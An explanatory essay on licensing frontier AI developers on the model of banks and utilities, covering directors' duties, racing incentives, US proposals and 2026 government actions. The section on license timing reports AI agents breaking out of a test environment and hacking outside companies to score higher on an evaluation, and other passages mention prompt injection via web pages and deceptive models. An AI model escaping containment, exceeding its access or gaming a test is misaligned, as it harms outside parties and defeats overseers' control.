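# Licensing frontier AI developers on the model of banks and utilities

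## What would a license with public-interest conditions add to ordinary rules?

Under proposals to license frontier AI developers, a company would need government permission to build the most capable AI systems and would have to keep meeting certain duties to retain that permission. American law already treats banks this way and, in a different fashion, the public utilities that supply electricity, gas and water. Under most AI rules, by contrast, a company may build what it likes and pays a penalty if it breaks a rule. A license is attractive because it might hold every competitor to the same limits and also make the people who run these companies answer to the public as well as to their investors.

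### Who would need permission, and of what kind

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, but a law needs a more precise definition. California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it reserves the heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, distrust thresholds based on computing power. They cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the same threshold in an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. They would instead define coverage by characteristics of the company, such as spending over $1 billion a year on advanced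 AI research and development. By their count, five to ten American firms were working at the frontier. The definition matters more for a license than for a disclosure rule, because a company that needs a license may not operate until officials approve it.

People use "licensing" for several kinds of government permission, which differ in what officials decide. Under registration, a developer tells the government who it is and what it is building. This helps the government understand the industry, but officials don't decide anything. Under certification, an outside body checks a company or product against a standard and vouches for it. Certification is often voluntary, and a firm can usually operate without it.

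Product approval is stricter. Officials examine each product before it reaches the market, as they do with drugs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a form of product approval in June 2026. He wanted mandatory testing of models for risks such as cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

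An entity license applies to the company and can cover everything it does, including how it protects its secrets and uses its own models internally. A charter goes further because it creates or governs the company itself, as a national bank's charter does. The term is ambiguous, since every corporation has a charter of some sort. The usual Delaware charter allows any lawful business and imposes no particular obligations in return.

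The timing of a license also matters. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a license to develop a model from a license to deploy it widely. It suggests that a deployment license alone might not be enough, since thieves can steal a model before its release and developers use their own models internally. Later events support this concern. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. A license that covered only product releases would not have applied to that test.

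Anderljung and colleagues write that officials enforce an ordinary rule after someone breaks it, whereas a license lets them act beforehand. Senate Bill 53 sets ordinary rules. A large developer does not need permission to train a model, but it must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or face civil penalties.

### What directors owe now, and to whom

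A license condition could govern a company's conduct or its directors' duties. The effect of a condition on directors' duties would depend on the duties they already have.

Directors manage a corporation on behalf of others and owe a legal fiduciary duty to the corporation and its stockholders. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide to the state law that governs many large American companies, divides that duty into care, which means informing oneself properly before deciding, and loyalty, which means acting in good faith for the corporation and not for oneself. The view that stockholders come first when interests conflict is called shareholder primacy.

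A Meta stockholder argued that sensible investors own a little of everything, so directors who serve investors must avoid harming the economy as a whole. The stockholder proposed that courts at least try applying this duty to "systemically significant" companies. The Delaware judge J. Travis Laster dismissed the case, explaining in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024) that directors serve the stockholders of their own firm, in their capacity as stockholders of that firm. The law can deal with harm to outsiders, such as pollution, which economists call an externality, through regulation or taxes. A company's founders can also write a different duty into its charter. But a company does not acquire a duty to the public merely by becoming important, and the same would be true of a frontier developer.

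In practice, boards have much more discretion than this suggests. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted properly and will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if most of the board had no conflict of interest and the directors acted carefully and in good faith. A board could hold back a model for six months of testing and lose revenue with little legal risk, as long as it believed the delay served the company in the long run. The leading case, which Laster quotes, lets directors consider other groups "provided there are rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders". Such benefits are not hard to find for a company whose product might cause a disaster. This discretion ends when the company is up for sale to the highest bidder, because the board must then get the best price.

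The same presumption protects a board that decides to rush, so Delaware law lets directors be very cautious but requires very little caution of them.

Directors have one firm obligation to uphold ordinary rules. They may not have the corporation break the law to make money, and they must make a good-faith effort to see that it complies. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) describes a case in which stockholders sued a food company's directors for failing to oversee food safety after a listeria outbreak killed three people. In that case, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that a board must have its own system for monitoring any "mission-critical" risk. For a licensed AI developer, breaching the license conditions would almost certainly be such a risk, since losing the license would end the business. So even a license that never mentioned directors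 would put safety on the board's agenda. The directors would still owe their duty to the corporation, though, and the people suing them would still be stockholders.

### Two labs and two routes

Restraint here means slowing, withholding or safeguarding an AI system in ways that reduce the developer's profit or weaken its competitive position. There are two main ways to increase it. The mandate route is to make rules that bind all competitors, so that no firm loses by complying. The purpose route is to change what a company is for and whose interests its directors must serve.

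A small example shows why the choice matters. Two labs each decide whether to restrain themselves or rush. The table lists what each lab earns, with Lab A's earnings first.

| | Lab B restrains | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A restrains** | 5, 5 | 1, 8 |
| **Lab A rushes** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If Lab B holds back, Lab A gets 5 by also holding back and 8 by rushing. If Lab B rushes, Lab A gets 1 by holding back and 3 by rushing. Lab A does better by rushing in both cases, and the same is true for Lab B, so both rush and get 3 each when they could have had 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

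Now suppose the government charges 4 to any lab that rushes. A lab that rushes against a restrained rival earns 8 minus 4, less than the 5 it would earn from restraint, and one that rushes against a rushing rival earns minus 1, less than the 1 it would earn from restraint. Restraint is now more profitable whatever the other lab does, so both labs earn 5 without paying any penalty. This is the mandate route, and it works on directors who care only about profit.

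Suppose, however, that only Lab A takes the purpose route, rewriting its charter to require its directors to show restraint whatever Lab B does. Lab B has no reason to follow, so it rushes and gets a payoff of 8 while Lab A gets 1, and the dangerous system is still built.

The penalty works only if officials catch offenders often enough. At a penalty of 4, they must catch a rushing lab more than 75 percent of the time. If they catch it only 50 percent of the time, rushing against a restrained rival is worth 6 on average, and labs again have a reason to race. The threat of losing a license might raise the penalty to 8, and catching 40 percent of offenders would then be enough. This stronger deterrent is one thing a license could add to a fine, provided the labs believe the government would really revoke the license.

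Industry leaders describe their position in similar terms. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the American government to help build the means to slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported the signatories' view that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one lab from slowing alone. The labs cannot easily agree among themselves to slow down, either. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that competitors who coordinate risk trouble under antitrust law, even where cooperation would clearly do good. A promise alone would also leave the numbers in the table unchanged, since each lab would still gain 3 by breaking it.

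The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky disputes the labs' account. "They could just stop," he wrote. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quoted his remark alongside the suspicion that big labs want rules in order to keep out smaller rivals. The table is a good reply to him only if its numbers are roughly right. Suppose that two rushing labs would cause a disaster that ruined them both, so that each earned 0 instead of 3. A lab facing a rushing rival would then do better to hold back and earn 1, so even a selfish firm would have reason to stop alone. The dilemma holds where most of the damage from rushing falls on other people, which seems the likelier case with AI but is an assumption.

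Anthropic is the closest real example of Lab A. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of those affected by the company's conduct. Its safety policy once included a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outran its ability to make them safe. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy, which it calls a voluntary framework, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the pledge was gone. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company warns that if one developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections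 would set the pace". A company has every reason to describe a retreat this way, but Anthropic did give up the pledge even though its directors were legally free to put safety ahead of profit.

Pressure can also come from inside a company. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, whose duty was to a charitable mission, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him soon lost their seats. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, attributes the reversal to staff and business partners who held a share of future profits. The board was protected from ordinary shareholders but not from these staff and partners.

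### What rules miss

The mandate route is therefore much stronger for stopping a race. Its weakness is that officials must be able to tell rushing from restraint and write down the difference in advance, which the table assumes they can do.

Much of what makes a lab dangerous is hard to put into rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan give examples that rules about models would not cover. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal committee meant to prevent such failures. Two models that are harmless enough alone might become dangerous when the company uses them together. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis wrote in Fortune (2026) that legislators could not write laws fast enough for AI even at their best, so "the real rules of AI are being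 drafted" in companies' own policies.

Someone inside the company makes each of these decisions, usually before any official hears of it. The argument for the purpose route is that a director with a duty to the public would have a reason to choose well where no rule applies. That is reasonable, but it does not show that a change of purpose is necessary, because rules can also target the organization itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a mandatory chief risk officer who reports to the board and regular disclosure of major decisions, however the company labels them. Neither measure requires a new theory of whom directors serve or, strictly, a license.

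### Three tests for joining the routes

A license could in principle combine the two by requiring every licensed developer's directors to protect the public. No firm would then be alone in Lab A's position, and the duty would cover decisions that rule-makers had not foreseen. Whether any actual license does this depends on the answers to three questions about its conditions.

Senate Bill 53 comes fairly close to binding every competitor, since it applies to every developer above its thresholds that California can reach. Anthropic's public purpose binds only Anthropic. An American license would bind only firms under American law, so a Chinese lab outside it could still act as Lab B.

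*Does it change whom directors must serve?* Laster takes a question from an older Supreme Court opinion to ask of anyone with a fiduciary duty: "To whom is he a fiduciary?" A condition that requires safety testing, however strict, does not change the answer. Directors still serve the company, and they comply because breaking the law would harm it. A condition changes the answer only if it makes directors owe something to people outside the company even when the company would gain by ignoring them.

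A public-interest duty means little if nobody can enforce it. At Anthropic, a trust with a public-interest purpose has the power to choose a majority of the board. According to the company's legal advisers, the parties that can sue the trustees for neglecting that purpose are the company itself and groups of its larger, longer-standing stockholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that stockholders are unlikely to sue trustees for allowing a strategy that is unsafe but profitable.

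## Who has proposed licensing AI developers, and how close has the United States come?

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency would check that developers met safety standards and could revoke their licenses. Altman also proposed independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself onto other computers. He did not propose changing the legal duties of company directors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar proposal soon afterwards, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

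In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues, including employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, described what a license to develop or deploy a frontier model might require. Developers would assess a model's dangerous capabilities before release and let outside experts examine it. The results would determine how widely developers could release the model, and they would have to keep monitoring it for new risks afterwards. The group considered licensing the strictest of several ways to enforce safety standards, and warned that a badly designed system could slow innovation and favor established companies.

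In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, outlined legislation to license AI developers. Their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) called for an independent oversight body to license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. License holders would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern their data and report harmful incidents. The framework would also have let people sue companies whose AI harmed them, though the companies' directors would still have owed their duty to the corporation.

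Congress did not enact the outline. In September 2025 Hawley introduced a narrower Senate bill that would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without complying with a Department of Energy testing program. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to hand over details of a model's training and design, but the ban would apply only to those who did not comply with the program, so the bill's strictness would depend on whether officials could also fail a model.

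### Would a license protect the public or the license holders?

Tom Wheeler, who wrote the Brookings commentary, used to chair the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves. His experience there made him doubt that licensing protects the public. Officials expected broadcast licenses to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. Wheeler writes that the industry got many of those expectations weakened or removed, until the licenses mainly protected the businesses that held them. He expects an AI license to protect the largest developers in the same way, because any license shuts out everyone who lacks one.

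Wheeler also thinks AI licensing is impractical. The FCC has to hunt for pirate radio stations, and during his time there it closed one that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Anyone can download a free AI model and modify it, so "pirate AI" would be at least as easy to set up as pirate radio. Wheeler agrees with Altman that the country needs safety standards and a new agency to enforce them, but he would apply the standards to everyone who offers AI, with or without a license.

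The comparison with radio is weakest on exclusion. The FCC has to turn some applicants away because two stations in the same town cannot share a frequency, whereas an AI regulator could license every company that met its conditions. Compliance costs might still keep small firms out, but a high threshold for requiring a license would largely prevent that. Ball and Ramakrishnan's suggested test of $1 billion in annual spending would exempt nearly every startup. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) would include startups that train frontier models so that they have a say in the rules, and he points out that their compliance costs would be small compared with their computing bills. A fast-growing challenger would still take on the full compliance burden just as it began to compete with the leaders.

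Free models are a more serious problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating a few large companies may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to this. A frontier license would still govern each new capability while only a few companies had it. How much that helps depends on how quickly the free models catch up.

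None of these replies addresses the erosion Wheeler describes, in which companies kept their licenses while the public duties attached to them shrank. The same could happen to AI licenses, especially since their holders would be among the richest companies in the country.

### Why license the company and not the model?

Licensing AI developers like banks rests on the assumption that the company is the right thing to regulate. One of two alternatives is to regulate uses. In 2025, a Texas bill, House Bill 1709, would have required risk plans from businesses that used AI in decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill was so broad that a small firm might have needed such a plan to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. Rules about use also come too late if a model learns during training to deceive people, because its users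 can do little about it.

The other option is to regulate models, usually those trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It is hard to define what counts toward that amount. Companies use AI to generate some of their training data, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to include the computing power used to generate it. They would also have to decide how to treat training runs that fail and restart, and small models built on a design found using a much larger model. A law could avoid these problems by covering any model with dangerous abilities, but then a developer could escape regulation by not looking for those abilities.

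Ball and Ramakrishnan base their main argument for regulating the company on a comparison between drugs and banks. A drug company cannot usually make a pill more dangerous after shipping it, so it makes sense for officials to approve each pill. A bank's product depends on how the bank behaves from day to day, and a failure inside the bank can make a safe product risky overnight. They think AI is more like banking and write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se." Users find ways around a model's safeguards, attackers hide instructions in web pages that the model reads, and a developer may use a flawed model to build the next one.

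This is a good argument about where to aim regulation, and it explains why approving each model at its release would miss a lot, but it is not an argument for licensing. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe possible requirements ranging from disclosure to the site-specific operating licenses and constant inspections of nuclear power plants, and firmly support only some form of disclosure. They do take one useful tool from bank law. If a developer split its spending among several corporations to stay under the threshold, officials could treat companies under common control as one.

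Regulating the company also lets the law govern its internal organization, including the chief risk officer that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention. They do not discuss the further step of placing a duty on the directors themselves.

### How the government began clearing models in 2026

In June 2026 the federal government began to decide when particular models could reach the public, although Congress had passed no law requiring companies to seek approval. The episode began in April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had made a breakthrough in hacking ability. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for frontier models. The order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

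Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On June 26 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman said the company had planned an open launch but changed its plans at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. By the end of July the government had lifted its restrictions on both companies' models after informal negotiations, Thomas writes. In early August it reportedly finished the voluntary framework but declined to publish it.

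The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing and that, after seeing what happened to Anthropic, no developer could safely refuse a request. OpenAI's decision two weeks later fits that explanation, although the company described it as part of its normal cooperation with the government. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

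"De facto product approval" would be a more exact term, because officials cleared or blocked particular models and placed no continuing conditions on the companies. The process did not address directors' duties. Nobody outside the negotiations could read the standard for approval, so a developer could not know in advance what would satisfy it.

The episode shows that the government can make a leading lab hold back a finished product within days, but it is much weaker evidence that such a power would stop a race. In the example of the two labs, a lab benefits from restraint when each expects the same penalty for rushing. If the government decides case by case and in secret, a lab has reason to hope for better treatment than its rival. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could clear one company's model while blocking a competitor's, perhaps because his family had invested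 in the first company, or give one political party early access to a model before an election.

The center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. ARI asks for more, including mandatory standards set by a government authority and substantive tests that every frontier model must pass before release. When it wrote, it knew of no law or proposal that required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. By August, members of Congress had introduced federal bills, including Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act*, whose stated purpose is federal oversight of both development and deployment.

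### Could the industry police itself under supervision?

Several people in industry and government wanted to replace the improvised approach with a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, self-regulatory organization that writes and enforces binding rules for its members, who are American brokers, under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

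Thomas proposed an AI version in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in June. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for one to be running before the end of the year. Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a frontier AI regulator that would follow the same model and report to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan.

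Thomas's own version is the most detailed. Every company with a model trained on at least 10^26 computing operations would have to join the body, whose staff would examine how members select data, train models and monitor them after release. Models would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment, even if only the developer's employees would use them. The body could order extra testing or stricter monitoring, and its government supervisor could suspend a model or impose a large fine. A company could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

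Foreign companies would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them, and American cloud companies could not offer a foreign model without certification. For free models, the company deploying the model would be responsible, and it could deploy only those on a register of cleared models. This partly answers Wheeler, although Thomas admits that a determined individual could still obtain a forbidden model.

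A body that an industry pays for and helps to run may end up serving that industry. Thomas's main protection against this is a board with a majority of independent members. FINRA's board, for comparison, has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. He also wants only the board to be able to remove its members, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. But his method for choosing the independent members would weaken the protection. Each would need majority support from the industry members as well as from the sitting independent members, so the developers' representatives could reject anyone they expected to be too strict. The supervisor, which would answer to the president, could also veto candidates and would have to approve every rule. Thomas accepts these compromises partly because he doubts that Congress would let a government agency pay engineers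 the $1 million a year they can earn elsewhere.

The independent members would sit on the regulator's board, leaving the developers' own boards unchanged. Thomas's plan for safety officers inside each company comes closer to the purpose route. The officers might need a license from the regulator before they could sign off on a safety evaluation, and they would be able to contact its board directly. An officer who signed a false evaluation would risk their career, much as an actuary does. That would give officers a professional reason to resist pressure from the company's directors, whose own duties would stay the same.

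### What developers must do now

A full version of this plan would need legislation. On September 29, 2026, the administration announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a looser set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On December 3 the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

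The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. The accord covers more of their organization than the June restrictions did, since it deals with teams and controls instead of single models. But it doesn't require companies to get permission, and it binds only those that signed. After June, a company might well be afraid to refuse to sign, and the same fear could keep it from leaving. That pressure would come from the administration in office, and the next one could drop it.

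The binding duties come from the states. California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both laws require developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A first violation of the New York law can cost up to $1 million, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). New York has also opened a register of large developers.

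Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and add a check on what developers say about themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

A $1 million fine is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue, so the state laws probably work more through publicity and the fear of lawsuits than through the fine. They belong to the mandate route, but they let each company decide how much restraint its own framework will contain, so a lab can comply by following a framework that requires little of it.

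### The Sanders-Casar permit and Amodei's veto

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed something much closer to a true license. On September 23, 2026, they presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its final approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill thus covers both the development and deployment stages that Anderljung and colleagues distinguished.

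The department's secretary would decide which systems counted as advanced and could move the threshold as the technology changed. Wilkins (2026) adds in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that developers would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers. Individuals could face 20 years in prison or a 10-year ban from the industry. In their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose a "corporate death penalty" for companies, a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

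The bill makes some systems ineligible for a permit. It bans superintelligence outright, which the sponsors' summary defines to include AI that merely matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that when the sponsors announced the bill, they said existing models could already automate research. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, which is true of weaker systems, but read strictly, it would ban much of what the leading labs now build. In November Casar also called for a "skinny bill" that would deal only with AI that designs and builds better AI.

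Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the full bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress when its sponsors presented it. Democrats won the November elections and will control Congress from January 2027. Wilkins reports that the bill is gaining momentum, but it is unclear whether moderate Democrats will support it, and President Trump could veto it. As of early December, it had not become law.

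Dario Amodei asked for mandatory testing of models in June 2026. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) adds mandatory risk assessments, evaluators who work inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training. It also suggests that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

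Under a license, a company has to wait for officials' approval, whereas under Amodei's plan, as outlined, it could train a model unless officials blocked it, so a slow or understaffed agency would let more training runs proceed. The waiting period would apply to every lab equally, and officials could check a number of days more easily than a judgment about risk. They would still need to know when a lab had begun using a new model internally, which the resident evaluators could tell them.

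### Do any of these plans reach the boardroom?

As of December 5, 2026, no American statute requires a license to develop frontier AI. The country came closest in June and July, when officials blocked and cleared particular models without a licensing law. Nearly all proposals for a more permanent system regulate what companies do without changing whom their directors serve. The clearest exception is Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act framework, which would put union and public-interest seats on company boards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

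The criminal penalties in the Sanders-Casar bill could change how directors behave. They cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, Reason notes, so a director could not safely ignore warning signs. But the threat of prison would give directors no new duty on matters the law does not cover. If a permitted model turned out to have a danger the department had not anticipated, the directors would weigh it as they would today.

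This pattern probably arose because directors' duties come mostly from state corporate law, and a member of Congress worried about dangerous models can regulate the models without changing that law. The proposals also came largely from people who see the danger as technical, including the heads of the companies, who had little reason to volunteer for a new duty to the public.

| Proposal or measure | What it covers | Who decides | Main conditions | Change to directors' duties |
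|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | AI above a capability threshold | New federal agency | Safety standards and audits | None |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Development or deployment of frontier models | Government regulator | Risk assessment, outside scrutiny, monitoring | None |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | General-purpose and high-risk models | Independent oversight body | Testing, risk management, incident reports | None |
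| Federal restrictions, June 2026 | Release of particular models | Commerce Department and White House | Unpublished | None |
| FINRA-style body, in Thomas's version | Frontier developers and their models | Industry body under a federal supervisor | Audits and safety evaluations | None, but safety officers could need licenses |
| Sanders-Casar bill, September 2026 | Development and deployment of advanced AI | Secretary of a new department | Plans, full access, approval before release | None in the sponsors' summary, but prison terms for violators |
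| White House Accord, September 2026 | Companies that sign; no permission needed | The companies, under White House deadlines | Safety teams and outside auditors | None |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Large frontier developers; no permission needed | State officials enforce | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits in Illinois | None |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Frontier training and models | Government can block training | Risk assessments, outside testing, waiting period | None |

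## What does a bank charter demand of a bank and its directors?

Representative Jayapal's proposal would bring bank-style charters to AI. The arrangement is unusual because nearly every American company gets its legal existence from a state, which requires little more than a form and a fee. A national bank gets it from a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which can refuse. The OCC supervised 997 institutions in February 2026, according to its *National Bank Chartering* (2026). Many other banks hold state charters, but a company generally needs either a national or a state charter before it can take deposits from the public.

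### From application to opening day

At least five people must apply together for a charter, though a company often backs them. They submit a business plan and the names of their proposed managers, and the public can comment. Under its regulations, the OCC must consider whether the organizers know banking law and whether the managers and directors have relevant experience. The bank must also have enough capital, a reasonable prospect of profit, and a plan to operate in a "safe and sound" manner, the usual standard for prudent banking. The OCC considers broader aims too, such as meeting the credit needs of the whole community, but these don't by themselves give the bank's directors a duty to anyone in that community.

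The profit test makes sense for banks because a bank that loses money for long enough will fail, and its depositors may lose their savings. The test would work badly for AI because a lab under pressure to show a profit has a reason to release models early. A regulator who wanted restraint might prefer a lab that could afford to lose money for a while.

A successful applicant first gets preliminary approval with conditions. The organizers then have about a year to raise the capital and 18 months to open. OCC examiners inspect the new bank before the agency issues the certificate that lets it do business. Deposit insurance requires a separate application to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). American Banker's *Why trust charters brought crypto companies into the fold* reported that Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, has called that process "so laborious and so slow".

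For its first three years of operation, a new bank usually needs the OCC's consent to depart significantly from its business plan. A similar condition would be useful for AI. A developer would need consent before, say, handing most of its research to its own models, even if officials had not foreseen that step and written a rule about it. But AI developers change their plans every few months, and a regulator used to the pace of banking might either delay harmless work or get into the habit of approving everything.

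Chartering decisions seem to be fairly consistent. Zaring (2025), in *Skinny Charters*, ran plagiarism software on recent OCC decisions and found that they resembled one another, which is some evidence that officials follow precedent, though the repeated wording might be boilerplate. Still, an applicant for a bank charter can read earlier decisions and the reasons for them, which no AI developer could do when the government was clearing models in the summer of 2026.

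### Keeping banks out of other businesses

A national bank may engage only in the business of banking and closely related activities. The Bank Holding Company Act also generally bars commercial companies from owning insured banks. Supporters of separating banking from commerce fear that a bank with a commercial parent would favor the parent's customers in lending, and that the combined company would have too much economic and political power. Zaring recounts that the industry fiercely opposed Walmart when it tried to enter banking in the mid-2000s, and that Walmart withdrew in 2007 without getting deposit insurance. Zaring thinks the separation has since broken down in practice, because commercial firms now offer accounts, cards and loans without owning a full bank.

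Under a similar rule for AI, Google could not own both a frontier lab and a search engine, and Meta could not own both a lab and a social network. Separation would stop a company from using its control of a leading model to favor its other products. But it might also make racing between labs worse, since an independent lab has no advertising revenue to support it while it withholds a model.

### Has the government given AI developers anything?

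Zaring writes that a charter is "nothing more than a license," but the law professors Lev Menand and Morgan Ricks argue in *Federal Corporate Law and the Business of Banking* (2021) that Congress created national banks to expand the money supply, which is a power of government. When a bank lends $100,000, it normally adds that sum to the borrower's account instead of handing over cash. The borrower can spend the new balance, so the loan increases the amount of money in the economy. On this view, private investors and managers are exercising a public power, and the limits on banks are the terms on which Congress delegated it.

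The public may ask more in return for a charter that delegates public power than for one that is only a permission. Each condition on a permission needs its own justification, usually that it prevents some harm. Congress has a much better claim to decide what a company is for and whom its directors serve when the charter delegates public power to that company.

The government has delegated no comparable power to AI developers. Labs trained frontier models for years without asking any federal agency or needing any special legal privilege. Some have benefited from public research and government contracts, but so have many other companies. One could argue that only governments should have a model able to break into computer systems across the country. That is a serious argument for control, but it is based on the model's danger rather than on a power the government granted.

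An AI charter would therefore need a different justification. It could be hazard, as with a nuclear plant's license, or a bargain in which companies accept duties in exchange for something they want, as with a bank charter. Patrick Haggerty, a consultant, told American Banker that a federal charter lets a crypto company replace a patchwork of state licenses with one set of standards and one regulator. It also lets the company apply for an account at the Federal Reserve, which gives direct access to the payment system. An AI developer would get only permission to continue its existing business, unless Congress added a benefit such as exemption from state AI laws.

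### What the statutes ask of directors

Under the U.S. Code's *Qualifications*, every director of a national bank must be an American citizen, and a majority must have lived for at least a year in the bank's state or within 100 miles of its office. The Comptroller can waive the residence rule, and can waive the citizenship rule for a minority of the board. Each director must also own shares in the bank or its parent, normally with a par value of at least $1,000, a trivial amount today.

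Each new director of a national bank swears to "diligently and honestly administer the affairs" of the bank, and not to knowingly violate the National Bank Act or willingly permit others to do so, according to the OCC's *General Instructions—Oaths of National Bank Directors*. The oath doesn't mention depositors or the public, and it adds little beyond solemnity, because directors of Delaware corporations already have to be careful, honest and law-abiding.

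The sanctions go further than the oath:

| Source of law | What a director may face | Who can bring the case | Whose losses count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 U.S.C. 93 | Personal liability for knowing violations | Anyone harmed; only the Comptroller can seek forfeiture | The bank's, its shareholders' and anyone else's |
| 12 U.S.C. 1818 | Removal, a ban from banking, fines | Federal bank regulators | For a ban, mainly the bank's and its depositors' |
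| State law, with a federal minimum | Damages for careless management | The bank, its stockholders or the FDIC as receiver | The bank's |

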